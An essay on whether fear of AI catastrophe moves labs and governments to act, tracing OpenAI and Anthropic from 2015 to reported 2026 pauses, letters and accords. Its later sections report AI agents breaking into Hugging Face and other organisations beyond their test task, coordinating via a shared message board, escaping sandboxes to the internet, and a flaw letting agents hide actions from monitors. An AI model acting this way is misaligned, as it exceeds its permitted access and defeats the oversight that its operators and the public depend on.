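In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran a programme for start-ups, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." That May he told Elon Musk in an email, made public years later through a lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." In December they and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory.

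Dario Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of ChatGPT, then left with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls a "haunting question" about whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the size of the risk depended on who built AI and how. He reasoned that a careful company could push its rivals to behave better by publishing safety methods for them to copy and by attracting the best recruits. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and thinks it makes the world safer than it would be without Anthropic.

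These founders took precautions, roughly as Dalio recommends, but they did so by building the technology they feared. The critics' best evidence comes from the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had shown a capable chatbot in 2021 but had not released it to the public. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that after ChatGPT's release, a Google manager declared a "Code Red" and set up a fast-track review so that products could come out sooner. Microsoft, which was using OpenAI's technology, launched a new version of its search engine, and its chief executive said that "a race starts today".

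People usually reply that others would have built these systems anyway. Google's unreleased chatbot supports that, as does the fact that Google researchers published the basic design behind modern language models in 2017. OpenAI's founders probably had more effect on when the race started and how many companies entered it than on whether it happened. A few years' difference could still matter a great deal if safety researchers needed the time.

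The belief that somebody else will build powerful AI can also be self-fulfilling, in Merton's sense. Each laboratory builds because it expects the others to, as American physicists did when they feared a German atomic bomb. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling". In his review of the essay, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei himself accepted racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

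Amodei admits to "a real tension" in his strategy, because being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. As evidence of this influence, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates cite a practice because they want the job. He also argues that Anthropic's strategy draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

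Anthropic's example might make rivals more careful, but the extra competition it creates might leave less time for safety work. Whether the company has reduced the risk of a catastrophe depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Struckman and Kupiec report that it gathered more than 50,000 signatures within two months. In May a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it.

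The industry did not pause. Musk signed the March letter about two weeks after incorporating his own AI company, xAI. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, and the company may not have been ready to train one. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold that year to $25.2 billion.

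Governments responded more than companies did. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models for safety before release. President Biden issued an executive order in October requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their test results. One of his aides told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to Biden's worries. In November, Britain held an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test new models.

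It is hard to say how much of this the letters caused. ChatGPT had reached about 100 million users by early 2023, which would have got politicians' attention without any letter, and the European Union had proposed its AI law two years earlier. The American measures were fragile. The promises were voluntary, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The British institute, however, still tests new models.

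### What the signatories were worried about

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. The study was coursework without peer review, and three quarters of the people they emailed didn't reply, so the results are only a rough guide to what signatories thought.

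Almost none of the signatories who answered had expected a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Others worried about misinformation, job losses, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, the concentration of power in a few companies and damage to the environment. Talk of extinction is said to distract people from many of these present harms.

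The letter's signatories mostly wanted it to get attention. Some hoped it would give nervous companies an excuse to slow down. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter had given the companies "some cover" and that they had probably slowed a little, although he said it was impossible to know. Others hoped to influence governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said the roboticist Alan Winfield.

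By that standard, the letter achieved more than its failure to stop any training suggests. But it is weak evidence about whether existential worry leads to prevention or paralysis, because so many of its signatories were worried about something else. The signatories also don't look like Pinker's fatalists. They doubted that the remedy they called for would happen, but they signed because they thought a public warning could lead to other remedies.

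Phillip Isola, who works on computer vision, told the students that many people in technology think "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it". Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, thought this was dangerous because people might have only one chance to get AI right.

### Do institutions get distracted?

Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that headlines about extinction lower people's concern about AI's present harms, but a legislature or a charity can be distracted even if its members are not. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out, step by step, the argument that talk of extinction is a distraction. Such talk supposedly adds to the hype and lets technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for regulating themselves. It also supposedly helps companies steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to write laws for systems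 that don't exist yet.

The paper finds these claims "largely unsupported". It argues that executives have long had a prominent say in policy, and that in industries such as tobacco they used it to play risks down. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images of real people), but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Biden's order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers. Google searches on AI ethics held steady or grew, and organisations working on it kept finding funding.

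This is useful evidence against the idea that governments have forgotten about present harms, although one of the paper's seven authors works for the institute that wrote the pause letter. It doesn't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Suppose donors give £10 million a year to work on present harms and £2 million to work on extinction, and a few years later they give £11 million and £30 million. Funding for present harms has grown, but a critic could fairly ask how much of the extra £28 million for extinction would have gone to present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Freire and colleagues still treat the effect on funding and institutional agendas as an open question, and answering it would take records of what donors and officials turned down.

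The paper does acknowledge some trade-offs. An engineer who removes biased or abusive material from a model's training data addresses a present harm, but on some views of existential risk, that work would not help control a more powerful system.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he said that it could burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation, and that it overlooked smaller models that might be just as disruptive. Commercial interest seems to have hindered rules on catastrophic risk at least as much as concern about present harms did.

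### A dropped promise and a real break-in

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped the promise. According to Semafor and Transformer, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Pinker once wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "straightforward: don't build one," but Anthropic's rewritten policy shows why this is difficult. The company's leaders were presumably no less worried in February than before, but they faced the same problem as the ten countries that share one danger. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that stops alone falls behind its rivals and achieves little for safety. The report therefore recommends a pause only if laboratories in several countries stop together and can verify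 that the others have stopped.

In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, but nobody had asked them to break into Hugging Face. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board for months, and that the company discovered this only after the break-in. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

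The July break-in did little economic damage and hurt nobody. It complicates Dalio's case in one respect, because the companies were running such tests to find out how dangerous their models were, and the tests gave the agents an opportunity to do harm. Similarly, the Y2K test in Los Angeles was a precaution, but it sent sewage into a park.

Also in July, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" urged people to prepare for a possible slowdown. Mowshowitz says many people became far more alarmed as details of the break-in emerged. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He added that the AI companies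 had not formally agreed to follow either rule.

### Amodei asks the industry to slow down

Amodei called for such an agreement on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar group of agents that was more capable but had no better aims might be able to take over the entire internet.

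He still thinks that a pause "made little sense" in 2023. The models of the time could not seriously deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two now would let researchers find and fix real faults. If he is right, the signatories of 2023 raised a reasonable alarm but asked for a pause before anyone could have made good use of it.

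The Anthropic CEO's plan had three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk also endorsed the call to slow down, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they had developed.

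The United States and China, the two governments that mattered most, opposed the proposal. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Later that month, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

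On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company set teams of agents to break out of their closed environments, found that the agents could reach the live internet through previously unknown flaws, repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Meanwhile, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests.

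On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord calls for companies to have internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

### What prompted each step, and what it cost

| Step in 2026 | What came just before it | Cost to those who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Pressure from competitors | None |
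| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Worry about the speed of progress | A signature |
| OpenAI's August and September pauses | Incidents | Weeks of delayed training |
| Anthropic and OpenAI agree to admit evaluators | Worry and incidents | Staff time, some risk to trade secrets |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Income from a new model |
| White House accord | Incidents, public concern, the call to slow down | Little so far |
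| Anthropic delays its next large model (November) | Worry, by its own account | At least six weeks, partly offset |
| OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence (November) | Worry, by its own account | None yet |

OpenAI's costliest steps were pauses that it made after something had gone wrong. Almost any company whose product had broken into another company's computers would have stopped to investigate, if only because its lawyers and customers insisted. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that worry about extinction leads to action.

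But earlier worry did affect how people handled the incidents. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the July break-in, are small non-profits that people worried about dangerous AI had set up years before. They had also tested OpenAI's internal systems, and in October they reported several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not verified this. Like the American ozone law, which passed while people were frightened of spray cans and was still in place when the ozone hole appeared, the two groups already existed when the incidents happened. Without them, OpenAI might have found it easier to treat a near miss as proof that its safeguards had worked.

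Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September at some cost to himself and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. NDTV reported that he left before his Anthropic shares had vested.

Evaluators have received somewhat less access than the promise to admit them suggested. Mowshowitz calls the promise an excellent commitment but says neither company has given evaluators everything an employee would see, because both have secrets to protect.

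### Six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities, until at least January. Smaller experiments continued. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay. Of the steps companies took in 2026, this comes closest to a sacrifice made out of worry alone, although the July break-in had helped persuade him to slow down. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to making them safer, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

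Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using that model to help build more capable ones. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which AI improves AI.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated what these measures would achieve, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. His median estimates were:

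| Measure | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each model | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |

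The six-week delay does so little because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the next model can start training with better methods. The figures for the waiting periods assume the rule stays in force for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. All of them are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. He praises the waiting period, but he also wants a much longer pause and an international agreement, so he may be inclined to find a company's measures inadequate.

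If he is roughly right, a company can delay its work by six weeks and gain the world only three or four days. Making a sacrifice is good evidence that somebody is worried, but it may do very little to reduce the danger.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", and he opposes stopping because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He believes even a careful American slowdown would fail without an agreement between the two countries.

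A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it passed each new level. OpenAI would track progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes them hard to compare. The proposal doesn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, argues that the proposal amounts to having no limits.

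### Are the warnings a form of marketing?

Some people think AI companies warn about their products to sell them, since a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. Romero lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people read Amodei's September essay. Anthropic first sold shares to the public two months after the essay, raising $81.3 billion.

A Chinese version of a UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports other suspicions about motives. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would hamper its competitors. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. The dispute was about whether federal rules should override state laws, and Amodei has since written that federal rules should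 mostly set a minimum. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, points out that slowing down could also help the laboratories financially, because each new model costs far more than the last.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge about regulation. He argues that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI in public, and that business loses influence as an issue becomes politically important. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* adds that frightening people would be a risky strategy for a company that wanted to avoid regulation. Amodei was working on AI safety by 2016, years before he had a product to sell. Financial interest can lead people to deny a danger as well as exaggerate it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips for new models, sees no need to slow down.

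Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, but the announcement may have had little to do with the rise. A broker also began recommending the shares that day, and they joined a major stock index.

Companies' motives are easier to judge from what they give up. Advertising can explain an essay, and perhaps a six-week delay from which Anthropic lost little. It is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI would shelve a finished model and let the public learn that the model had not reliably followed instructions. Fear of another embarrassing incident might explain that decision better.

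Companies may also be sincerely worried but unable to do much by themselves. An agreement among competitors to slow down together might break antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. Only a government can remove that obstacle, and so far the states have done more than the federal government to regulate AI. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

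Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if he isn't satisfied with its security by January. According to Yahoo Finance, investors might see the effects of a longer delay in the second half of 2027. Anthropic would then be giving up an amount of money that its new shareholders could measure, so the delay would be much harder to explain as marketing.
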